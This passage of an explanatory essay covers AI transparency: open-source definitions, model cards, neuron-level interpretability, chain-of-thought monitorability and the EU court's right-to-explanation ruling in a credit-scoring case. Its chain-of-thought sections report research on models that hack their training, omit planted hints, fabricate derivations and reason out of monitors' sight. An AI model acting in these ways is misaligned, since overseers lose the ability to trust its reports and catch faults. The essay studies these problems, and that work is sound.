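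Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free software projects, object that this weakens the meaning of "open source". A model released without its training data can't be rebuilt the way an open-source program can. Users also lose some of the freedom to study it. For example, a doctor who finds that a model recommends a dangerous dose can't search the data for the faulty text behind the error. Phrases such as "skilled person" and "substantially equivalent" are open to interpretation, and testing whether a description of the data is good enough could mean spending millions to train a second model.

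The OSI replies that developers cannot lawfully share some data. A hospital may be able to train a model on patients' records but could never publish them, and the law on copying text for training differs between countries. If developers had to release all their training data, open-source AI would be limited to models built from freely redistributable material. The OSI accepts that data help people study a system and its biases, but argues that people can modify the system without the original data by adjusting the weights with new examples.

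Developers have made thousands of adapted versions of Llama although Meta never released its training data, which supports the OSI's position on the freedom to modify a model. The critics have the better case on the freedom to study one, because some questions can only be answered from the data, such as whether a model scored well on a test because it had already seen the questions. Giving releases that include the data their own name would be more informative than using one term for both kinds of release.

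The definition does not require developers to release the data, but it still requires much more than either California's law or the EU's template for training summaries, and most well-known models fail it. The OSI's reviewers passed OLMo and the Pythia research models from the non-profit EleutherAI, and failed Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Phi-2. Llama's licence is also an obstacle because it bans certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Meta, which advertises Llama as open source, rejected the OSI's definition and said that no single definition existed.

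### Models called open

In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse surveyed more than 45 text and image generators. They rated each system as open, partly open or closed on 14 features, including training data, code, documentation and licence. Many systems that their makers called open source were "open weight" at best, a practice Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call "open-washing". According to *Nature*'s news report on the survey, about half of the models came with no details of their datasets beyond generic descriptions.

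The open-source label also has legal value. The EU AI Act excuses providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for authorities and information for businesses that build on the model, unless the model poses a systemic risk. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and it must still publish a summary of the training data. A company can thus avoid some transparency duties by releasing weights that few people can interpret. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warn against judging a model's openness by its licence alone, because a model can be open in some respects and closed in others.

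Their work continues as the European Open Source AI Index, which sorts the 14 features into three groups:

- availability, which covers the weights, the training code, and the data for both the basic model and the version offered to users
- documentation, which includes a scientific paper, a model card and a datasheet describing the data
- access, which covers the licence and the ways of running the model

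The separate entries are more useful than any ranking that combines them. A combined score lets a developer make up for withheld data with a paper and a convenient software package. That is reasonable for a start-up choosing a model to build on, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model was trained on her medical records. Most entries also record only whether a component is public, not whether the documentation is accurate.

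### The cards and their empty sections

A *model card* is meant to give people the information they can't get from the weights. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), as a short document with nine sections. They cover the model's details, its intended use, the groups and conditions that may affect its performance, the measures of performance, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations and caveats. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its card broke down the errors by age and gender and showed that the program wrongly saw smiles on older men much more often than on other people. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this. (Developers of the largest models write longer system cards.)

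Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, encourages everyone who uploads one to add a card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 of these cards. Only 44.2% of the models on the site had one, though those models accounted for about nine in ten downloads. Many of the models without cards were probably experiments that nobody else used, so the low figure makes missing cards look like a bigger problem for a typical user than they are.

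More worryingly, while about three quarters of the cards had something on training, only about 17% covered limitations, 15% evaluation, and 2% environmental impact. Developers tended to describe what they had done but not how well the model worked or where it might fail, which is what a clinic or a school would most need to know before using it. The study could check whether thousands of cards included a section, but not whether its contents were true, so a card with one vague sentence on limitations could count as complete.

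These figures were already out of date when they were published in 2024. Hugging Face has since grown to more than two million models, and the site now offers a template and tools for writing cards, so the share of models with a card may have moved in either direction. Liang and colleagues also wrote cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and saw a moderate association with higher weekly downloads, which may give developers a reason to write detailed cards.

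Meta's card for Llama 3.1 8B is detailed on some points and vague on others. It gives the hours of computing and an estimate of the carbon emissions, which almost no other developer did in the 2024 study. It also reports scores on many tests. It gives the amount of training data (more than 15 trillion tokens) and a cut-off date, but describes the source only as publicly available online data. Developers choose what goes into a card, and nobody reviews it before publication. Outsiders can check Meta's scores by rerunning the tests on the released weights, but they have no way to check the description of the data.

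### What researchers can read in the weights

If people could work out what the weights do, they would depend less on the developer's account of the model. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to do this by finding the parts of a network and showing what each one causes. Much of the argument in late 2026 is about whether single neurons are the right parts to study.

A neuron in a language model takes in numbers from earlier layers and produces one number, its activation. The model multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to its running state. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, for a total of 458,752. Each neuron has its own 12,288 weights, and together the neurons' weights make up about 70% of the file. Most of the other weights belong to the *attention* mechanism, which moves information between tokens, and to the tables that turn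 tokens into numbers and back.

For several years, most researchers thought that studying individual neurons would not explain how a network works. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. In Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second model instead. Any error in the second model then became an error in their account of the first.

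In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread this evidence. The neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Cammarata retrained the old image model with modern design improvements and found that at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%.

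A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The jump to 90% comes from better tools and newer models, but also from a different view of what counts as one job. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might count two unrelated jobs, while someone who had watched the neuron develop would count one. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such thresholds, and calls his essay a working hypothesis. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so the unexplained 2–4% would be between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

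Other groups have tested parts of this view more strictly. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied a newer Qwen model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to distinguish random text from passages that made a neuron fire, with 95% accuracy.

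That last test is fairly easy. A description such as "texts about Colorado" would separate the right passages from random ones even if the neuron responded to every state in the Rockies. A stricter test would use passages that almost fit the description. Tigges and colleagues also report that some neurons serve several functions.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. It found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One of its examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, which pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires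 did not mention John. Changing a single fact usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to that fact.

The number of neurons involved is itself an obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in error to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Reading a ten-second description of each neuron in the largest model's count would take 33 days without a break, for one token. Researchers who trace a particular answer can often narrow it down to far fewer neurons, so this is a rough upper estimate of the work rather than a typical case.

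The critics quoted in *Media Monitor* doubt that much has changed. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the picture significantly, and Chris Potts of Stanford thought it little more than a hunch. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right because they measure different things, just as a person might know nine in ten words on a page and still be unable to follow the argument. In Creel's terms, the new work is progress on structure, while most of the learned algorithm remains unknown.

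### From a neuron to a reason

Suppose the welfare office replaces its scoring software with an adapted version of Llama 3.1 8B, which reads each housing application and recommends payment or investigation. It recommends investigating the cleaner with irregular shifts. A researcher traces the recommendation to a few hundred neurons, including one that responds to changing income, and shows that switching this neuron off reverses the recommendation.

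This would be an impressive finding, and it fits the standard definition of such work in one recent paper. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls for explanations of the model itself, in terms of causes and mechanisms, that a test could prove false. But the cleaner still wouldn't know which facts about her the office relied on, or what evidence would change the outcome. An inspector would want to know whether the model generally treats people with irregular earnings as suspects, and whether the law allows that. Both could start from the neuron, but the inspector would still have to examine many cases, and someone would have to compare the cleaner's file with her payslips.

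Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites mortgage assessment as a case where opacity is a legal barrier to using AI, because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. Naming a model's neurons would remove that barrier only if someone could also show that those neurons determined the decision and state the reason in terms the borrower could dispute.

Simple interpretations of a model's internals can also be wrong. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tested the common assumption that each direction in a model's internal space stands for one concept. Hewitt found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. If a company told a regulator that it had found the direction for fraud and weakened it, the regulator should ask for tests of the model's behaviour before and after the change.

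Reading the weights is currently more useful to a technical auditor than to a user or an official. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours trained into open-weight models, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods developers had used to make models forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and most appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A developer could state in good faith on a model card that a model had unlearned such material, and an outsider with the weights could now show that it had not.

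The weights are most useful to the cleaner if someone runs the model, which doesn't require knowing what any neuron does. If the office published its adapted model and its exact instructions, her adviser could run her application through it many times, changing one detail each time. The adviser could make her earnings steady, change her postcode or add a child, and see which change altered the recommendation. Meta's original file would not be enough, because it lacks the office's changes to the model and the facts the office entered about her.

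## The reasoning a language model shows

Language models can also produce text about their own working, which people can read without studying the weights. Developers now train *reasoning models* to write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm.

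This looks like transparency about a process, because the steps come in order and in ordinary language. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the text to people thinking out loud, which often gives some insight into their reasoning, and calls it "pre-interpreted" because nobody has to translate it from numbers. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, likens the steps to what a tutor might say. If the welfare office used a reasoning model, the cleaner's file might contain the sentence "Her income changed in four of the last six months and the March payslip is missing, so this needs a check." She could respond by sending the payslip, but she couldn't act on a list of neurons.

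*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that the text is also part of the computation. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed series of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which holds intermediate results as paper does in long division. Developers also usually reward only the final answer, not the steps, so training does less to make the steps look good. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training.

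This argument applies only to tasks too long for a model to complete without writing out its steps. On easier tasks, a model may still write out steps because it learned to in training, but the answer may not depend on them.

### Readable, faithful and visible

A chain of thought can fail to inform people because they can't understand it, because it doesn't accurately describe what produced the answer, or because they never see it.

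A model's written reasoning may not be readable. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding only results during training can push the reasoning away from ordinary language. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and found its raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret", according to a government minister quoted by The Stack.

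A text is *faithful* if it identifies the factors that caused the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. It doesn't have to report every calculation. Suppose someone adds a note to the triangle question that wrongly gives the sum of the sides as 32 cm. If the model copies 32 into its last step and doesn't mention the note, the steps still read smoothly, but they leave out what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for faithfulness:

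- Each step matters, so replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- The answer depends on the steps.
- The steps include every important cause.
- The reasoning is sound by the standards of logic, law or whatever field it belongs to.

They say the last condition is not strictly required, but then list it among four that are jointly necessary. It is better to leave it out, because an accurate report of bad reasoning is still faithful, and people looking for mistakes need such a report.

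How much of a model's reasoning users can see depends on the product. Many services show only a summary, which a model writes from the raw steps. A summary can be easier to read, but it can't restore a cause of the answer that the raw steps left out, and it may omit others. Summaries can also be missing, as up to 80% were in some of AISI's longer tests, according to OpenAI documentation quoted by The Stack.

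### Planting a hint

Researchers can't yet read a model's reasons off its weights, so they have no complete record to compare the text with. They can, however, introduce a cause that they know about and see whether the text mentions it:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "the answer is C".
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
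4. Count how often the reasoning for those answers mentions the hint.

Suppose researchers do this with 1,000 questions and the model switches to the hinted option on 300. If the hint appears in the reasoning for 90 of those 300, the score is 30%. The other 700 questions don't count because the hint may have had no effect on them, in which case leaving it out of the reasoning would be accurate.

Models can also give different answers to the same question by chance. If repeating the questions without any hint moves 30 answers to the option the hint suggested, the hint probably caused only about 270 of the 300 switches. If all 90 mentions fall among those 270, the score rises to 33%. About 180 answers out of 1,000 then had a cause that the text left out, in a test where the researchers had planted that cause. Neither score means that two thirds of everything the model writes is false.

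Turpin and colleagues (2023) used an early version of the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct answer always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the answer in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

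In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied the hint test to reasoning models. Researchers inserted an answer into the question and, when the model switched to that answer, checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues. They write that models "almost never" acknowledged the hint, which is too strong for a rate of 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures are a starting point for comparison and do not describe current systems.

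A low score can also exaggerate the problem, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. A few paragraphs can't contain everything that happens in a large network, so a hint may be missing only because the text is a compressed account. The problem is more serious when the text describes reasoning that the model did not use. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with invented arithmetic that arrived at 4, and an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

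*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin and colleagues, documents similarly misleading reasoning on naturally worded questions without planted hints. For example, a model might miscalculate the triangle's long side as 16 cm and then use the correct 13 cm a few lines later without noting the change, which an attentive reader could notice from the text alone. Arcuschin and colleagues describe such cases as real but rare and say that most chains are faithful. The hint tests show that a convincing text can omit the decisive cause, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

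The cleaner's adviser could check the written steps in the same way when rerunning her application with one detail changed. If changing only the postcode altered the recommendation, but the steps gave only irregular income as the reason both times, the office would be relying on a stated reason that had not decided the outcome. If the new postcode made no difference, the adviser could rule out only the postcode as an unstated reason.

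### Harder problems without written steps

Models need written steps for fewer and fewer tasks. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

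AISI measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without writing out any working. It rated difficulty by the estimated time a student who does well in mathematics competitions would need. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the best model tested earlier was about 6 minutes. AISI also found that recent models are better at controlling what their reasoning contains when instructed to, but the report has no data on how common this is in ordinary use.

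A problem that takes a good student 40 minutes is probably harder than deciding whether a housing application needs a second look, so the model at the welfare office might be able to reach its recommendation without the steps in the cleaner's file. Those steps could still be accurate, but the argument that models must write out their reasoning on hard tasks would no longer be a reason to trust them.

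In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined what drives this change. They found that a model's ability to reason without written steps improves as its *perplexity* falls in the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's next-token predictions are. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. Later training by reward and training on text from other models can increase control over what the written steps contain.

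Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. In the blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence of the link between perplexity and monitorability and urges every leading laboratory to publish its own figures. Developers lower perplexity on purpose to make models more capable. If the link holds, written reasoning may therefore become less informative even at a company that conceals nothing, and a legal duty to publish the text would not reverse that.

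OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that OpenAI did not intend this (Mills, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). The company disputes a press report that a new technique made the model's thinking less transparent. Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the model's apparent ability to solve hard competition problems without writing out its reasoning "extremely concerning" (Semafor, *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate*, 2026).

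The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards written reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output. This stage made the reasoning more informative in all three test models where earlier training had degraded it, and it also helped models whose reasoning was intact. The experiments used research models, so they don't establish whether the method would work on a leading commercial model or how much it would reduce performance.

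### Useful evidence or false confidence

Korbak and colleagues, a group of about 40 researchers from universities, institutes and most of the leading developers, think visible reasoning is imperfect but worth preserving. They accept that reasoning that looks harmless is weak evidence of safety, and recommend reading it alongside other checks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* supports their view, reporting that reading a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at its actions and answers. The conference version of that work, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of reasoning are usually more informative than short ones.

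Barez and colleagues warn that a model's chain of thought can give a false sense of transparency. They collected 1,000 research papers on chain-of-thought methods from April 2024 to June 2025, and found that 21.7% treated the chain of thought as an account of the model's actual computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so. These shares are rough, because a language model classified the papers from excerpts and some fields had few papers (law and finance had 13). Still, they suggest that the mistake is common even among specialists.

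Lay users may be more easily misled. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that text in the form of reasoning makes a system appear to think and understand, and that people then defer to it instead of using their own judgement. A doctor might accept a wrong diagnosis because it follows six tidy steps of reasoning. The paper recommends limiting visible reasoning in high-stakes settings, and not presenting it as an explanation until research shows that it is faithful and useful, and that it helps people reject wrong outputs.

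These positions are closer than they sound. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use written reasoning for monitoring and communication, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers. The papers disagree mainly about how far to trust written reasoning, which depends on what someone uses it for. Arcuschin and colleagues sensibly say that it is better suited to flagging unreliable answers than to certifying good ones.

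For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations at the welfare office are faulty, and the written steps reveal the fault in 60 of them. Checking every text is well worth doing because it finds those 60. The other 940 texts look fine, but 40 of them, or about 4%, belong to faulty recommendations. If a newer model does more of its work without writing it down and the steps reveal only 20 faults, 80 of the 980 texts that look fine are misleading, or about 8%. That is close to the 10% error rate the office would have if nobody read the texts. The steps would still help the office find mistakes, though fewer than before. But if the office treated steps that look fine as proof of a sound decision, it would be wrong about twice as often, and nothing in the files would alert it.

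### Why developers show a summary

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and wanting to keep the option of monitoring the full reasoning. If that reasoning were public, a rival could train its own model on millions of worked solutions.

The third reason is that publishing the chain of thought could make it less informative. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should let everyone see it, so that users could report problems. They warned that companies would then have a strong incentive to train models to write reasoning that looks safe and avoids legal or reputational trouble, and that such reasoning would reveal less about how the model reached its answer. They made no recommendation either way.

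The argument is plausible, though it also suits companies that want to keep the text secret for other reasons. It supports withholding raw reasoning from the public more than from regulators or outside researchers, who can read it in confidence, and it gives no reason to withhold test results. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish measurements of monitorability in their system cards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter of nearly 30 pages on the subject. In Europe, a code of practice has developers file such reports with the AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

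Such test results describe how a model behaves across many cases. The welfare office could use them to judge how far to trust the written steps in general, but the cleaner would still need the office itself to account for the decision in her file.

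## One decision explained: the Austrian credit score case

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over decisions that a machine takes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 bans such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also insist on human intervention and contest the result.

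According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman a contract at €10 a month because an automated check had rated her as not creditworthy. The court papers call her CK, and the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) carried out the check.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain its logic. D&B had told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything else. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this explanation did not allow her to understand her score. The judgment was final, but D&B sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough.

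CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert. The expert thought D&B should give her the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also thought D&B should list the scores it calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the information D&B had sent her showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court worried that companies could send people false explanations, and in 2022 it asked the EU court what "meaningful" requires.

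### Whether the right existed at all

Lawyers had disagreed about this since 2017, when Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi published *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision. The GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" only in Recital 71, which isn't binding. The binding phrase about "the logic involved" appears in Articles 13, 14 and 15. Articles 13 and 14 govern the notices companies give people about the use of their data, often before any decision has been made. Because Article 15 uses the same phrase, Wachter and colleagues concluded that it too covers only the system in general.

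Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, at least to exercise rights such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of account can be separated, since someone who understood a system and knew its inputs could work out why it produced a particular result.

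The Court of Justice's ruling of 27 February 2025 largely matched the position of Selbst and Powles. The Court compared language versions of the GDPR, some of which call for "useful" or "relevant" information and others for "significant" information, and decided that these meanings complement each other. It then considered the purpose of Article 15 and reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The article therefore gives them a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. The Court used Recital 71 to interpret the binding article, although Wachter and colleagues had treated the recital's wording as a sign that the right was missing.

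Wachter and colleagues had also stressed that the GDPR's rules would cover few decisions. The ruling did not change that, because the right still applies only to automated decisions with a significant effect.

### What the company has to explain

Under the ruling, a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the company used. A company can't use its system's complexity as an excuse.

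Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Although the Court ruled against D&B's brief answer, it therefore did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. It suggested that national judges could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far a change in a person's data "would have led to a different result". Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation*. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed such explanations for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, written with Chris Russell, soon after arguing that the law did not require explanations of individual decisions.

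A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exception. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted for CK.

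The Court only partly addressed the worry about false accounts. A company that describes a procedure it did not apply breaks the law, and D&B had to explain why the result it sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal. But CK might not be able to check the new explanation herself. She might have to rely on an authority or a court, and the City of Vienna had already accepted an answer that a court had found inadequate.

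### Three answers to one applicant

An invented score shows how much the form of an explanation matters. Suppose a phone company accepts applicants who score at least 600, and a credit agency calculates the score like this:

score = 500 + 0.05 × monthly income in euros + 10 × years at current address − 60 × missed payments

An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has lived at her address for three years and has one missed payment on file. Her score is 500 + 100 + 30 − 60 = 570, so the phone company turns her down.

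| What she receives | What she learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The formula and the pass mark | The weight of every factor and the effect of any change | Which data about her the agency used |
| "We considered income, time at address and missed payments" | The kinds of data that counted | The direction and weight of each factor, and how close she came |
| "With no missed payment, you would have scored 630 and passed" | One fact that decided the outcome | What else would have been enough, and whether the other rules are fair |

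Suppose she paid the bill on time, but the supplier credited her payment to the wrong customer and recorded hers as missed. The counterfactual leads her straight to the error. If she knew her score, the formula would also reveal it, though less directly. She would calculate 630, see that the agency got 570, and realise that the 60-point difference equals one missed payment. The list of factors would not help her, and D&B's statement about "equal weighting" was hardly better.

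If the payment really was late, the counterfactual is accurate but of little use to her, since she can't change the past. It would be more useful to learn that €600 more a month would have been enough. Someone who suspects discrimination needs different information. If the formula also took points off for living in certain districts, the sentence about the missed payment would still be true, but she wouldn't know that her address had counted against her.

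This formula is so short that sending it with her data would probably be a good explanation, since the Court's objection was to complex formulas. But a short formula is also the hardest to keep secret once a company starts explaining its decisions. The counterfactual in the table shows that a missed payment lowers the score by exactly 60 points, and four applicants with suitably different data could work out the whole formula by comparing their scores. An agency with a simple model therefore has the strongest case for secrecy, even though it has the least excuse for not explaining.

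The example also assumes that one party knows both the score and the pass mark. In practice, the phone company may set the pass mark without telling the agency. The agency could then tell her that she would have scored 630, but only the phone company could tell her that she would have passed.

### Many ways to have passed

She needed 30 more points, and several changes would have supplied them:

- no missed payments (630)
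- €600 more income a month (600)
- three more years at her address (600)
- €200 more income and two more years at her address (600)

All of these are true counterfactuals, so someone has to choose which to send. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended looking for the smallest change that reverses the decision. To compare euros with years, they divided each change by how much that factor typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by €1,000 and time at an address by four years, the extra income counts as 0.6 and the extra years as 0.75, so income is the smaller change. If incomes typically vary by only €500, the extra income counts as 1.2 and the extra years become the smaller change, even though her data and the formula are the same. They also saw value in giving people several different counterfactuals, which makes it less important how the changes are measured.

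With a complex model, the number of candidates grows rapidly. Schufa, Germany's dominant credit agency, drew on more than 250 possible factors, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. There are 31,375 ways to choose one or two of 250 factors to change, even before deciding how far to change each one. Many of these changes would be useless to an applicant, such as being ten years younger. The effect of each factor may also depend on the others, so removing a missed payment could help one applicant and make no difference to another.

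A company with that many true statements to choose from can pick the least awkward one. It might tell the applicant to wait three years without mentioning the payment she could have disputed. The ruling doesn't say which changes a company must report. A reasonable rule would be to report every factor that could have reversed the decision by itself, starting with those the person can correct or change, which would take three sentences for the invented score.

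### When explanation methods disagree

Companies often use a different kind of explanation, which scores how much each factor contributed to the result. Two such methods can contradict each other even about the formula above. One might compare the applicant with a person who has zero on every factor, and another with an average customer. Suppose customers on average earn €3,200, have lived at the same address for eight years and have 0.5 missed payments, which gives a score of 710.

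| Factor | Compared with zero | Compared with the average customer |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €2,000 | +100 | −60 |
| Three years at address | +30 | −50 |
| One missed payment | −60 | −30 |

In the first comparison, only the missed payment counted against her. In the second, it mattered least and her income was the main problem. The arithmetic is right in both columns, and the results differ because each column uses a different comparison.

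Complex models add another source of disagreement because one factor's effect can depend on another. Suppose a missed payment lowers the score by 60 points only for people who have lived at their address for less than five years. Either clearing the payment or staying at the address longer would restore those points. A method that changes one factor at a time would attribute all 60 points to each factor, while one that divides the loss between them might attribute 30 to each.

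*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, tested how often this happens. They interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement, turned the answers into numerical measures, and applied six leading explanation methods to eight models and four real datasets. The methods often disagreed. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) points out that practitioners then have little evidence for trusting one explanation over another. It proposes letting developers adjust the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This would help a company avoid sending conflicting letters, but methods that agree can still all be wrong.

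*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther et al., 2025) goes further. It counts an explanation as informative if it narrows down what the model could be, and proves that several popular kinds, including counterfactuals, are not informative for complex models unless one can assume something about the model's shape. Someone who knows that the invented score is a simple sum can learn from "no missed payment gives 630" how many points a missed payment takes off anyone's score, but without knowing anything about the formula, they would learn only about this applicant.

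That is a serious problem for an auditor but a smaller one for CK, who asked about her own case. Counterfactuals also have an advantage that the disagreement studies make easy to overlook. An authority can test one by entering the applicant's data without the missed payment and seeing whether the score is 630. It can't test the claim that income was "the main reason" until someone specifies a method and a comparison. For a person who has already received one false account, as CK apparently did, an explanation that an official can check in minutes is worth more than a fuller one that nobody can check. (Language models' written reasoning raises the same difficulty.)

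### What regulators and courts have required since

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit industry's trade body within two weeks of the ruling. It said that general descriptions would probably no longer be enough, that explanations had to address the individual case, and that companies claiming trade secrecy might have to show the authority the material. It also warned that they could face fines.

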